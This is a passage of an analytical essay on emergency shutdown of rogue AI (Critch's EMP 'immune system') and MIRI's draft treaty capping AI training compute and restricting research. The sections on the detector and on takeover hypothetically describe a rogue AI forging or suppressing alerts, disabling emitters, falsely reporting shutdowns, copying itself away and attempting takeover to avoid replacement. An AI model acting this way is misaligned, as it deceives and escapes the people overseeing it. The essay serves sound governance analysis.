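Critch wants someone to be able to destroy AI hardware in an emergency. He thinks humanity should develop tools for this, such as non-nuclear devices that produce an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of energy that can overload electronic circuits. Disabling machines this way is much nicer than using explosives or brainwashing people. But he opposes AGI developers planning to build the tools themselves. If an AGI carries out the attack, or even recommends it, there is the added danger that it is deceiving its makers.

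*“Pivotal Act” Intentions* gives as examples of an emergency an AGI that has leaked onto the internet and an irresponsible nation developing AGI unsafely. These require very different powers. Almost everyone might welcome the shutdown of a leaked AI, including the company that lost it. But a nation that wants to keep its computers would see their destruction as an attack, whoever ordered it. Even in Critch's short description, the tool is meant both to deal with accidents and to coerce governments.

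A commenter suggested that technical and political ability trade off against each other. Unlimited ability of either kind would make the other unnecessary, but any realistic plan needs some of both, and the less it has of one, the more it needs of the other. Critch liked this idea and added that technical ability mostly helps people act alone, while political ability helps them respect other people's boundaries and consent.

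Governments currently have too little ability to locate an escaped AI and too little legal authority to shut it down. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that US authorities could not lawfully cut the power to one fast enough. They might not know where it was running, its data centre might have backup power, and much of the law on who may order what is unclear. In two recent events, data centres kept running on backup power after losing their connection to the grid. An EMP device beside the servers would disable them despite the backup generators, but officials would still have to find the AI and have the authority to set off the device.

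### The immune system

*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* describes the immune system in one sentence. The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes far more secure, and a distributed network of non-nuclear EMP emitters physically shuts down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents. Creating this system would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies separately designed, built and installed the emitters in different jurisdictions.

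Critch thinks the distributed process would be safer because it wouldn't change the whole world at once. He also thinks it would be easier, since nobody would alarm others by trying to transform the world alone, and no laboratory would have to recruit people who think like villains. He doesn't predict that the process will succeed. Because the example needs many more details, he asks readers to assume for the sake of argument that the immune system would be enough.

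Pulses weaken with distance, so the emitters have to be close to their targets. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) looked at the much larger pulses from nuclear weapons exploded high above the ground. Each would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150 explosions. A building with metal siding and no windows would still reduce the field inside it tenfold. Vermeer left out high-powered microwave weapons, a non-nuclear alternative, because they looked hard to use on a global scale.

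Critch's emitters would therefore have to be inside or right next to the buildings they might disable. Governments could make this a condition of an operating licence for a few thousand data centres. But Critch writes "any tech infrastructure", which taken literally means putting emitters in offices, universities and eventually homes.

### Yudkowsky's questions

Yudkowsky asked in reply whether "way more secure" meant that superhuman AGIs had rewritten every system to be unhackable, even through physical flaws in the chips. He asked how the "world global dictatorship" running the emitters would monitor every computer, and what violence it would inflict on countries that refused. He also asked whether AI drones would kill political leaders who opposed the plan, to limit civilian casualties, and who would control those drones. Finally, he asked whether anyone was sure that the dictatorship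 would stay friendly to its citizens.

He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary these things are. Critch's proposal sounded less scary but was vaguer, and nobody could tell whether it really was less scary until Critch filled in the details.

The dictatorship in Yudkowsky's version is unfair to Critch, who had said several states and companies would run the network, and the drones are Yudkowsky's own addition. But somebody has to monitor the computers no matter who is in charge, and some countries may still refuse to take part. If forty countries install emitters and one country with large data centres doesn't, a rogue AI can copy itself there, and a company that wants to build one can move there. The forty can accept the gap and hope, or pressure the last country with sanctions and ultimately with force.

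A commenter who builds hardware and software systems explained that Rowhammer, the flaw Yudkowsky mentioned, works only under very restrictive conditions. The attacker corrupts data by disturbing a computer's memory, but has to know the exact hardware and software and run code on the machine for minutes or days without interruption. Engineers can already make a satellite's computer effectively unhackable by giving it fixed code, very few inputs and two duplicate computers to check its results. So part of Critch's more secure internet is ordinary engineering. But a rogue AI would run on general-purpose computers, and fixing their code would take away the ability to run new code that makes them useful.

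### False alarms

The same commenter asked how the system would decide that something "appears to be running rogue AI agents". It would have to distinguish a rogue AI from criminal hackers, government agencies such as the US National Security Agency, and security researchers testing systems without permission. The commenter believed that a non-nuclear pulse still needs a chemical warhead, in which case every false alarm would launch a missile.

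Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) point out in *AI Kill Switches* that emergency shutdown systems are routine in refineries and chemical plants. But a refinery's system monitors one plant for conditions its engineers already know to be hazardous, while the immune system would monitor millions of other people's machines, almost all of them harmless, for something nobody can define well.

A made-up example shows why this is a problem. Suppose the network watches 10 million installations, 10 of which are running rogue AI, and its detector catches 99% of the rogue ones with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The network would correctly shut down about 10 installations and wrongly shut down about 10,000, so only about one in a thousand shutdowns would hit a rogue AI. These figures cover a single round of checks, and the network would have to keep checking.

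For half the shutdowns to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million. A second, equally accurate and independent test would achieve this by clearing all but about 10 of the 10,000 false alarms. But to be independent, it would have to use different evidence. If the first test examines network traffic, the second might need to examine the programs on the machine, or who rented it and why. Reducing wrongful shutdowns is therefore a respectable reason to ask for more surveillance.

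The commenter proposed having people review each alarm before the system acts on it. At an hour per alarm, 500 reviewers would take 20 hours to review 10,000 alarms, and a rogue AI might well have copied itself elsewhere by then. The reviewers would also have read the private traffic of about 10,000 owners who had done nothing wrong. Even with this review, if each rogue AI has a 1% chance of escaping detection, there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one of the ten will escape. People who believe that a single rogue AI would be fatal will want a more sensitive detector, which would normally produce more false alarms.

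### Fooling the detector

A rogue AI would also have reasons to attack the detector. The commenter sketched a fairly robust design in which a cluster of computers inspects the traffic and sends alerts to a supervising machine. The supervisor has no connection to the wider internet, and each alert reaches it through a simple device that can send messages only in a fixed format. Each inspecting computer also sends the supervisor a signal about a hundred times a second, so the supervisor detects when an attacker crashes one.

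An attacker that took over an inspecting computer could still forge an alert and, if it also fooled the reviewers, direct the shutdown at a target of its choice. It could also suppress the computer's alerts, which would look the same as finding nothing. Another participant added that an AI might disable the emitters, move to shielded computers, or intercept the order to fire and falsely report that the emitter had worked.

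This participant thought the designers would have only four options, all bad. An imprecise detector would shut down practically everything if it triggered easily, and would let rogue AIs through if it didn't. A precise detector that never needs updating would require the designers to solve a very hard problem permanently, without seeing later kinds of AI. If they keep updating it, a rogue AI can attack the people who write the updates.

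As with the definition of a GPU, whoever writes the updates could add targets unrelated to rogue AI, such as an opposition party's website.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) warns that finding the hardware a rogue AI is running on could be very difficult or effectively impossible. An AI that has spread across personal computers would be much harder to stop than one in a data centre. The paper's list of measures for slowing the spread includes strong identity checks, or proof that a customer is human, at cloud providers, online financial services and freelance work sites. These checks could help a great deal, because an AI that can't rent computers or earn money is less dangerous. But a system for monitoring machines would then also identify everyone who opens an account with these services.

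### What changes when many states run it

An emitter in the United States might have to fire into China or Russia if the rogue AI seemed to be there. The hardware engineer thought this "could be awkward" unless the other country had already agreed to the plan. Vermeer has a similar worry about nuclear pulses, which would look exactly like a first strike to a government that had received no credible explanation.

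Distribution helps a lot here because China could run the emitters in China and Russia could run those in Russia. Vermeer found that none of the global measures the United States might take alone was likely to be reliable, and recommended that countries coordinate before a crisis so that they can respond quickly on their own territory. Sharing evidence would be useful too. In a RAND exercise, participants played the president's security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that identifying who was behind the attack was a key need in shaping the international response.

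The drawback of requiring this consent is that each state can refuse to fire. The alternative is a voting rule, and the results depend heavily on which rule is chosen. Suppose five states judge every proposed shutdown independently, each with a 90% chance of approving a justified one in time and a 5% chance of approving an unjustified one. If any one state can fire, almost all the justified shutdowns happen, but so do 23% of the unjustified ones. If all five must agree, unjustified shutdowns practically never happen, but 41% of the justified ones fail. With a simple majority, 99% of justified shutdowns happen, along with about 0.1% of unjustified ones.

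This is probably the best argument for Critch's approach, since no single developer could check its own mistakes this way. Real states would do worse, because allies tend to vote together and all five might trust the same faulty detector. A majority rule also allows three states to destroy equipment in a fourth against its wishes, which raises Yudkowsky's question about countries that refuse again.

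Distribution also affects who can abuse the system. Nobody could turn the whole network against an enemy, but every government would have a device for disabling computers within its borders. Some would use it against newspapers and dissidents, and say that their computers had appeared to be running rogue AI. A group of states could reduce this risk by requiring foreign approval for domestic shutdowns, though the governments most likely to abuse the system would be the least likely to agree to this.

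A gradual process also gives people time to learn. Engineers can find faults in the first hundred emitters before anyone installs the next thousand, and a parliament can decide to stop at large data centres. However, spreading the work among many institutions doesn't reduce the amount of monitoring required. If rogue AI could be running on any of 10 million installations, fifty democracies would together have to monitor all 10 million, just as a single dictator would. Critch also doesn't say under what conditions the system could end, and it would presumably have to run for as long as anyone could build or release a rogue AI.

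### Two meanings of "safer"

Rob Bensinger objected to Critch's claim that a distributed process is safer. "Safer" can mean less likely to cause a bad outcome, or less likely to be followed by one. When US regulators blocked Covid-19 tests early in the pandemic, the policy was safer in the first sense because it reduced the harm that faulty tests might do, but the lack of testing led to much more harm overall. Similarly, a rule against pivotal acts may stop one project from causing a disaster but still leave everyone exposed to the next project.

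Bensinger expects some AGI to destroy the world within a few years of the first AGI being built, unless a pivotal act or process is completed first. He also expects careful projects to be much slower than careless ones. More partners and procedures would slow the careful projects further, and might push them to cut corners on safety to make up the time. He likes measures that slow the whole field today, but thinks it would be close to suicidal to burden the most careful group once it is building its AGI.

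Delay could also broaden the control required. If an immune system took fifteen years to negotiate, much smaller computers would be able to run dangerous AI by the time it began work, so it would have to monitor more places from the start. Critch could fairly reply that this is a reason to begin the process early, and that his proposal to show outsiders the evidence before AGI is meant to do that.

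Another participant thought Bensinger's framing made people overlook small steps that might add up, and estimated a 2–5% chance that the solution would be a pivotal act of the kind people on LessWrong usually imagine. Bensinger gave pivotal processes about the same chance. Much of their disagreement was over whether AI would improve gradually enough for institutions to respond, and how likely disaster was if they did nothing unusual. Bensinger welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but objected to Critch's wish to discourage talk of pivotal acts. He argued that even a 10% chance that one will be necessary is a good reason to plan it carefully and in public.

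### When ordinary defence is not enough

A commenter on Critch's first post doubted that anyone needed to shut down the other projects. The first safe AGI might help people withstand attacks, deter hostile AIs by threatening to disable any that tried to harm many people, and help rivals reach compromises. Its owner would probably also have a growing lead in money and research.

Byrnes (2022) argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that good AGIs would fail to protect the world in many scenarios. Attacking may be easier than defending, people may not trust a good AGI enough to let it do what defence requires, and the defenders may lack the resources. Better cybersecurity, global coordination and a more resilient society are unlikely to solve these problems. That leaves extreme options, such as forcibly preventing the creation of all other AGIs, relying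 on friendly AGIs that don't accept correction from people, or building a massive defence system against all AGIs after an AGI-related catastrophe. Byrnes doubts that any of these is likely, and thinks that even small mistakes in carrying them out could be disastrous.

If this is right, Critch's process might begin with consent and still end in one of these measures. An AGI that refuses correction would be the worst of them for scope creep, because nobody could later narrow its job or switch it off. The defence system built after a catastrophe closely resembles Critch's immune system, except that frightened governments would build it with little time to argue about limits.

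All this depends on whether attack is easier than defence. Defending successfully against one weapon, such as hostile nanomachines, wouldn't settle that question, because a superintelligence would choose a method that favours the attacker, as *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* points out.

There is also some hope that the first rogue AIs will be weak. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* suggests that a model that expects its developer to replace it within months might attempt a takeover even with little chance of success. A failed attempt could persuade Critch's neutral outsiders, whom demonstrations had not persuaded, to act while they could still confine the emitters to large data centres.

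## A treaty cap on AI training that tightens as algorithms improve

In November 2025, MIRI published a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues that spells out what many states would agree to, which Critch doesn't do in detail. The United States and China would lead a coalition that keeps anyone from training an AI on a scale that might lead to ASI, for decades if necessary. People could keep using today's models, and companies would still own their chips, but the coalition would have to know where nearly all those chips are and what they are being used for.

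### The limits on the first day

The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP has to hand over the code and data in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Anyone may train a model below 10²² FLOP without permission.

Post-training, the further training of a finished model, has its own ceiling of 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025, developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Many of these are free to download, so nobody can take them back, but the coalition could still try to stop people from making them much more capable.

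A ceiling on total FLOP would be hard to enforce by itself, because even a slow computer can reach any total given enough time. The draft therefore also limits speed, and any cluster of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s must be in a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, exchange data faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work on a job together. The rule covers three eight-chip servers in one building and every supercomputer, whatever its use.

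The owner of an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could easily do a training run that requires approval (10²² FLOP), but would need years to do one that the treaty bans (10²⁴ FLOP). One H100 performs 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so 16 of them perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶. Assuming they manage half that rate, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data, they would reach 10²² FLOP in 14.6 days and 10²⁴ in four years. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers, which the chips process twice as fast, and get 7.3 days and two years.

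The fit is much worse for post-training. At the same efficiency, 16 H100s reach 10²³ FLOP in 146 days with 16-bit numbers and 73 days with 8-bit numbers. Somebody could download a powerful model and train it past the legal ceiling in under three months on chips that no inspector visits. For this to take two years as well, the coalition would have to monitor every cluster above 1.6 H100s from the beginning.

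### How the cluster limit shrinks

The limits stay useful only while a dangerous AI takes more computing than they allow. If the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor *g* each year, the largest cluster that the coalition can safely leave unmonitored after *t* years is

N(t) = 16 / gᵗ

measured in H100s. It shrinks to a size *n* after ln(16/n) / ln(g) years.

Scher and colleagues use *g* = 3, which lowers the limit to about five H100s after one year and to a single H100 after two and a half. According to MIRI, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the limit would reach home computers after about 3.5 to 4.6 years. With a much lower *g* of 1.5, it would reach one H100 after 6.8 years and home computers after 9.5 to 12.5.

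The FLOP ceilings would have to fall at the same rate. At *g* = 3, the ban threshold would fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in 4.2 years. The ban would then cover training runs that, when the treaty came into force, a student could have started without telling anyone.

Smaller clusters are also harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could easily locate a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. They set the limit at 16 chips partly because anything lower looked increasingly infeasible, though they concede that it might have to drop to 8. At *g* = 3, it would have to do so in less than eight months. States would have 120 days to find all the clusters above 16 chips and move them to monitored sites, and by then the limit ought to be 11.

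The draft lets the head of the coalition's technical body lower a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. Either country could therefore stop an unnecessary reduction from lasting longer, but it could also force a return to the old limit after better algorithms had made that limit ineffective.

A single invention could lower the limit at once by as much as years of steady progress would. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. A similar gain on the treaty's first day would reduce the limit from 16 H100s to 2.2. If progress then continued at *g* = 3, the limit would reach one H100 in about nine months and home computers in 1.7 to 2.8 years.

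Even 7.2 may be too low. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with the LSTM, an older design, and estimated that transformers needed about 77 times less computing at the scale of 2017's training runs. A gain that large would lower the limit from 16 H100s to a fifth of one, which is within the range of a home computer.

### What the formula assumes

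The most important assumption is that the first limit has no safety margin, so any algorithmic progress makes it too loose. Scher and colleagues say they set the limit below the level they expect to be dangerous, partly as a buffer against better algorithms. If a dangerous AI would take ten times the permitted computing, every date above comes 2.1 years later at *g* = 3. If it would take a hundred times as much, each date comes 4.2 years later.

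A hundredfold margin is a reasonable guess for 2025, when the largest runs passed 10²⁶ FLOP without causing a catastrophe. But the margin shrinks with or without a treaty. The draft is now a year old, so a hundredfold margin would have shrunk to about 33-fold at *g* = 3, or to tenfold at *g* = 10.

The formula also assumes that nobody has yet trained the dangerous model. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that training a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but running it may take only a few. Once such a model existed, the coalition would have to monitor clusters of a few GPUs immediately, however slowly algorithms were improving. Ordering the developer to delete the model wouldn't be enough, because other states couldn't confirm that every copy was gone. Barnett, who also co-wrote the draft treaty, counts a model as dangerous even if all it can do is substantially help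 to build a more dangerous one, so the margin is smaller than it looks.

Another assumption is that nobody trains a large model by linking many permitted clusters, much as people might link slower processors to get around a ban on fast chips. Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters or further reducing their permitted size. Internet providers could also look for suspicious data transfers, and intelligence agencies could search for the people responsible.

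Finally, the formula assumes that home computers never get faster. If their speed grew by a factor of 1.3 each year, the limit would fall to their level after 2.8 to 3.7 years instead of 3.5 to 4.6. On the other hand, the formula counts only speed, and a home computer may also be short of memory.

### How fast the computing needed is falling

The estimate of a threefold yearly fall comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, who studied only pre-training, the long first stage of training, in language models from 2012 to 2023. Anson Ho is now less confident in that estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho reports that updated data give a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 64 times per year. Ho's best guess for all training, including post-training, is now about 10 times per year, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50.

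Aaron Scher, the draft treaty's first author, has moved even further from the figure in the treaty. For MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher measured how the smallest training run that reached each of a series of benchmark scores changed between 2023 and 2025. Two ways of averaging the results gave a 60-fold and a 16-fold fall per year. Scher settled on about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. At 20-fold per year, the limit of 16 H100s would shrink to less than one within a year.

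The method is simple, but its results for individual scores varied widely, from a yearly fall of about 2-fold to one of about 30,000-fold. A critic in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought this range showed that the method was unreliable. The critic added that developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks, and that training figures leave out the extra computing recent "reasoning" models do each time someone uses them. Yet the critic agreed that 3-fold was too low, and predicted a roughly 13-fold fall over the next year for one score.

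Scher's comparison of two Qwen models also makes a rate well above 3 plausible. The second model came out seven and a half months after the first, took about a tenth as much computing to train, and did better on the benchmarks.

These figures measure how quickly others catch up with a capability that somebody has already reached. Developers often catch up by distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's abilities and needed only 3% of its training budget. But the treaty is meant to prevent capabilities that no model has yet, and if it works, there will be no large model to distill. A rate of 20 is therefore probably too high for the capabilities that matter most here, although it may be about right for copying the strongest models that exist when the treaty begins.

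### Why small computers may gain less

The formula applies the same *g* to every cluster, but better algorithms may help large training runs more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by removing improvements from a small model, usually one at a time, and measuring how much more computing it then needed. Together, the tested improvements made the model only about eight times more efficient than an LSTM. Adding published estimates for other improvements still gave less than a hundredfold gain between 2012 and 2023, compared with the 22,000-fold gain in Ho's earlier paper. A hundredfold gain over eleven years is about 1.5 times per year, the slow rate used above.

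For large runs, the extrapolated gain was about 3,360-fold, or 2.1 times per year. Most of it came from the switch from LSTMs to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data, both of which help more as training runs get larger.

A second experiment found a similarly slow rate. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models with the published methods and datasets of different years, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP each. Efficiency rose by a factor of 1.57 per year from 2019 to 2025, and better data contributed about three times as much as better model designs.

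But the "small" runs in these experiments use far less compute than the treaty would leave unmonitored. At half speed, a single H100 performs 10¹⁹ FLOP in under six hours. In a year it performs about 1.6 × 10²², slightly more than the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues got their higher figure of 2.1. So the slow rate doesn't tell us much about somebody who runs one H100 for a year. The higher figure is also uncertain, because the researchers extrapolated it from experiments below 10¹⁸ FLOP to runs thousands of times larger.

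*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that computing power drives progress among the largest models, while technical improvements have their greatest effects on models below the frontier. It also finds that one developer may need up to 61 times as much computing power as another to reach the same capability. A training limit that is safe for developers with ordinary methods could therefore be far too loose for one with more efficient secret methods.

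A cap on computing, like the destruction of chips, might help the treaty by slowing algorithmic progress itself. If transformers look better every year mainly because developers train them with more computing, that part of the progress ends when the computing stops growing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an earlier version of the Gundlach paper to separate out the gains that don't depend on scale, which come to only 2.6-fold from 2012 to 2023, or about 9% per year. At that rate, the limit would take around 30 years to fall from 16 H100s to one. This is surely too optimistic, since it leaves out the better data that Patel and Han found so important.

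Researchers would also change what they work on. They have had little reason to look for methods that suit small computers while large ones were available. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that under a lasting limit on computing, they might develop algorithms that make increasingly good use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Such algorithms would undermine a limit on cluster size.

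### Why falling prices are a poor guide

The falling price of AI does not show that training needs are falling just as fast. The price of a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the test, but Tadepalli explains that this reflects cheaper hardware and changes in pricing as well as better algorithms. Developers also spend more on training a small model so that it costs less to run. Cutting the computing needed to run a model tenfold in this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training. The price can therefore fall while training gets more expensive, and someone trying to build the model in secret would need a larger cluster.

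The threefold yearly fall that remains after researchers remove the effect of hardware still applies to using models, not training them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that people easily mistake it for confirmation of the threefold figure for training, because the two numbers happen to be almost the same.

Leaving prices out, these are the dates that the formula gives for the main estimates, assuming no safety margin:

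| Yearly fall in training needs | Basis | Limit reaches one H100 | Limit reaches home computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Small-scale experiments | 6.8 years | 9.5–12.5 years |
| 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, large runs | 3.7 years | 5.2–6.8 years |
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues | 2.5 years | 3.5–4.6 years |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | 1.2 years | 1.7–2.2 years |
| 20-fold | Scher's later estimate for MIRI | 0.9 years | 1.3–1.7 years |

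The lower rates seem more likely under a treaty, because a treaty would stop the growth in computing and deprive developers of larger models to copy. But even a rate of 2.1 would bring the limit down to the level of home computers within seven years, while Scher and colleagues want the halt to last for decades if necessary. A hundredfold margin would add only about six years at that rate. Their draft therefore also restricts research on better algorithms.

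## The treaty's research ban, inspections and way out

A cap on computing limits only one source of AI progress. Developers also improve their methods and data, so models would get stronger each year even if a coalition controlled every chip. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, but they don't think a halt could last without those restrictions.

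They worry about sudden breakthroughs as well as the steady yearly fall in computing needs. The coalition can at least tell from a steady fall that its limits are getting too loose, whereas another invention as important as the transformer might come without warning. Researchers might also find a way to build AI without deep learning, the training of large neural networks on which today's models depend, and the new method might need far fewer chips. People learn from much less data than today's models do, which suggests that much more efficient methods are possible.

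### What researchers may not do

Article VIII of the draft restricts research that would bring ASI materially closer or make the treaty harder to verify. In software, this means better ways of training general-purpose AI and ways of spreading a training run over many sites that inspectors don't visit. In hardware, it means faster or more efficient AI chips and better ways of making them. A data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity, which makes it easier to hide.

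A division of the coalition's technical body decides which restricted research may continue under monitoring and which must be banned. Governments also may not fund, host, publish or teach banned research. Without such a long list of prohibitions, a company in one country could hire a programmer in a second to operate chips in a third, and each government could claim the research had happened elsewhere. But a government that took the list literally would have to stop a university lecturer from explaining a banned training method to students.

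Most applied work stays legal. The draft encourages research on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate models and robots for particular tasks, and the technical body can let developers exceed the training ceiling for uses such as self-driving cars and safety tests. These provisions probably protect most scientists who only use AI. They help scientists who study learning itself less, because a method that lets a model read X-rays after seeing fewer examples may also make a general-purpose model cheaper to train.

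The ban may also extend to other kinds of AI if they start to look like a route to ASI. Scher and colleagues mention AI modelled on the brain, connectomics (the mapping of the brain's connections), genetic algorithms and the rule-based programs of early AI. They reason that a ban on machine learning alone would encourage ambitious researchers to work on whatever it left out, much as a ban on GPUs would encourage designers to disguise their chips. They define AI broadly for the same reason, but admit that the definition may be too broad and should clearly exclude things like spellcheckers. A neuroscientist who maps mouse brains could therefore come under the treaty later without changing their work.

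### Ideas that are secret from the start

The main legal precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which restricted all information about making atomic weapons or nuclear material until officials chose to release it. People call such information "born secret" because the rule covers even an idea a private citizen has just had. US courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. They might have done so in 1979, when the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case. MIRI's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) examines how a similar classification of AI research could be challenged in court, including under the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

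Other precedents in the draft come from cryptography. US officials used arms export rules to hold back private work on it until 1996, and they have issued hundreds of secrecy orders on related patents under a 1951 law. These cases do show, as Scher and colleagues argue, that governments can restrict research. But officials were treating cryptography as a weapon, and nearly everyone now needs it to protect online shopping and private messages.

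### Checking on researchers

Chip inspectors can't enforce a research ban by themselves. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that developers worked out about half of the innovations behind two leading models with fewer than eight H100s, or around 10²¹ FLOP. Eight H100s is half the largest cluster that the treaty leaves unmonitored, and 10²¹ FLOP is a tenth of the computing that requires permission. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size, so governments also have to watch people to enforce the ban.

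Under Article IX, each member state must have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers working near the restricted areas, punishes violations, and gives people a secure way to report banned discoveries they make by accident. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers in any member state, track where they work, and place permanent auditors in high-risk organisations. A researcher's own government could sit in on the interview to prevent misconduct.

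How intrusive this becomes depends on how many people count as relevant. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000 and attendance at the main AI conferences at about 70,000. Around a million people work for the most important hardware companies, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. If one official can interview 200 people a year, annual interviews would take 25 officials for the company staff, 350 for the conference-goers and 50,000 for ten million people with basic knowledge. Scher and colleagues expect to need only the smaller groups, which seems right as long as useful research requires rare skills. If it stopped requiring them, a register of a few thousand names would miss most of the people able to do it.

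Under Article X, governments would also use their intelligence services to look for violations. Members would have to protect people who report violations, offer them and their families asylum, and treat any secrecy clause in their contracts as void. Members could also demand a challenge inspection, in which inspectors get access to a suspected site within 24 hours. No country would have to accept more than 20 of these a year.

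But a challenge inspection needs the consent of every member of the coalition's Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own laboratories. The two governments most able to build ASI would therefore rely heavily on spying to check on each other. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a suspected state no right to refuse a challenge inspection, although no state has yet demanded one.

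Scher goes further than the treaty and lists 28 ways to verify or support the ban. They include search warrants from an international judge, sting operations, software that records what employees do on their work computers, and AI systems that review a company's code and report only violations. The list also includes polygraphs, though Scher notes that scientists haven't established that they work for screening. Some measures are gentler, such as rewards for whistleblowers. The US financial regulator has paid over $2 billion under a similar scheme since 2010. Scher warns that some of the 28 may be undesirable, and doesn't try to specify which research governments should ban. That makes the burden on researchers hard to judge, because a search warrant for a short list of dangerous methods would intrude much less than one for anything that might improve AI.

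### What the ban might achieve

The research ban might work even if governments catch few violators. Scher informally guesses that prison sentences, stigma and the loss of investors could cut effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a cut to 10% would mean that computing needs fell by a factor of about 1.12 a year instead of three. The limit on unmonitored clusters would then take 25 years, rather than two and a half, to shrink from 16 H100s to one.

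Losing 90% of researchers would probably slow progress by less than 90%, because large numbers of researchers get in one another's way and repeat work. If progress varied with the square root of effort, the limit would reach one H100 in eight years. This is still a large gain, and it is the best argument for the ban. Governments could delay having to monitor everyone with a good computer by monitoring some thousands of researchers now.

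AI may complicate this, because it may be doing much or all of the research by the time a treaty comes into force. Anyone can copy an AI that does research, and a small one can run on a home computer. Scher points out that strict monitoring of AI systems raises fewer moral and legal objections than strict monitoring of people. But to tell whether an AI is doing banned research, an inspector has to know what its users ask it to do, and Scher's catalogue includes checks on the content of AI use. Most of that content would come from people with no interest in building ASI.

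The United States and China could also use the information for other purposes. The technical body must pass everything it receives to both governments unfiltered, so that each can verify the treaty for itself. This could include other countries' training data, inspection results and details about individual researchers. The draft requires inspectors to protect commercial and personal secrets, but it has no rule about what the two governments' agencies may later do with the information. An agency might want to recruit foreign engineers who it learns are unhappy at work, or use what it learns about how a foreign company trains its models to help a company at home.

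### Who can change the ban

The technical body can redefine restricted research as the field changes. Its head, the Director-General, can also extend the ban in an emergency, under the same 30-day rule that applies to the cluster limit. Some power of this kind is unavoidable, since nobody can list methods that haven't been invented yet.

Either Council member can veto the technical body's decisions, so neither China nor the United States could use the ban to close a laboratory in the other country merely because it was a strong competitor. But the veto also makes the ban hard to narrow. Once both governments have agreed to broaden it, either can block a reversal indefinitely. Scher and colleagues consider this an advantage because it protects the treaty from short-term pressure to relax the rules.

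Members outside the Council have much less say. All members can attend a review conference every three years and recommend amendments at any time, but amendments take effect when the Council agrees to them. The Council's existing members also decide whether to admit more states to it. If the United States and China decided to ban brain-inspired AI, a Brazilian laboratory would have to stop working on it even if Brazil's government disagreed.

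### When members may use force

Article XII lets any member act against a state or group that appears to be developing ASI, even if that state never signed the treaty. Members should normally try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first. After that, they may sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre. MIRI has compared the coalition to a defensive military alliance.

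The treaty's rules on force are fairly strict. An attack must be necessary and proportionate. The attacker must limit harm to civilians, publish its reasons, state what would make it stop, and stop when the danger is over. The attacker may not use the attack to annex territory or change a government. If members followed these rules, they would be much less likely to turn a strike on a data centre into a wider war.

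They would mostly be judging themselves, though. A member doesn't need the Council's permission to attack, and the Council reviews the attack only afterwards. Since the Council needs consensus to act, it presumably couldn't condemn an American or Chinese attack unless the attacker agreed.

The threshold for lawful force can also fall over time. Under Article II, anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build ASI, and those limits have to fall as algorithms improve. A run that needed no approval in the treaty's first year could count as an attempt to build ASI several years later. Seizing a university's chips over such a run might be proportionate, though bombing the university surely would not be.

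### How the halt could end

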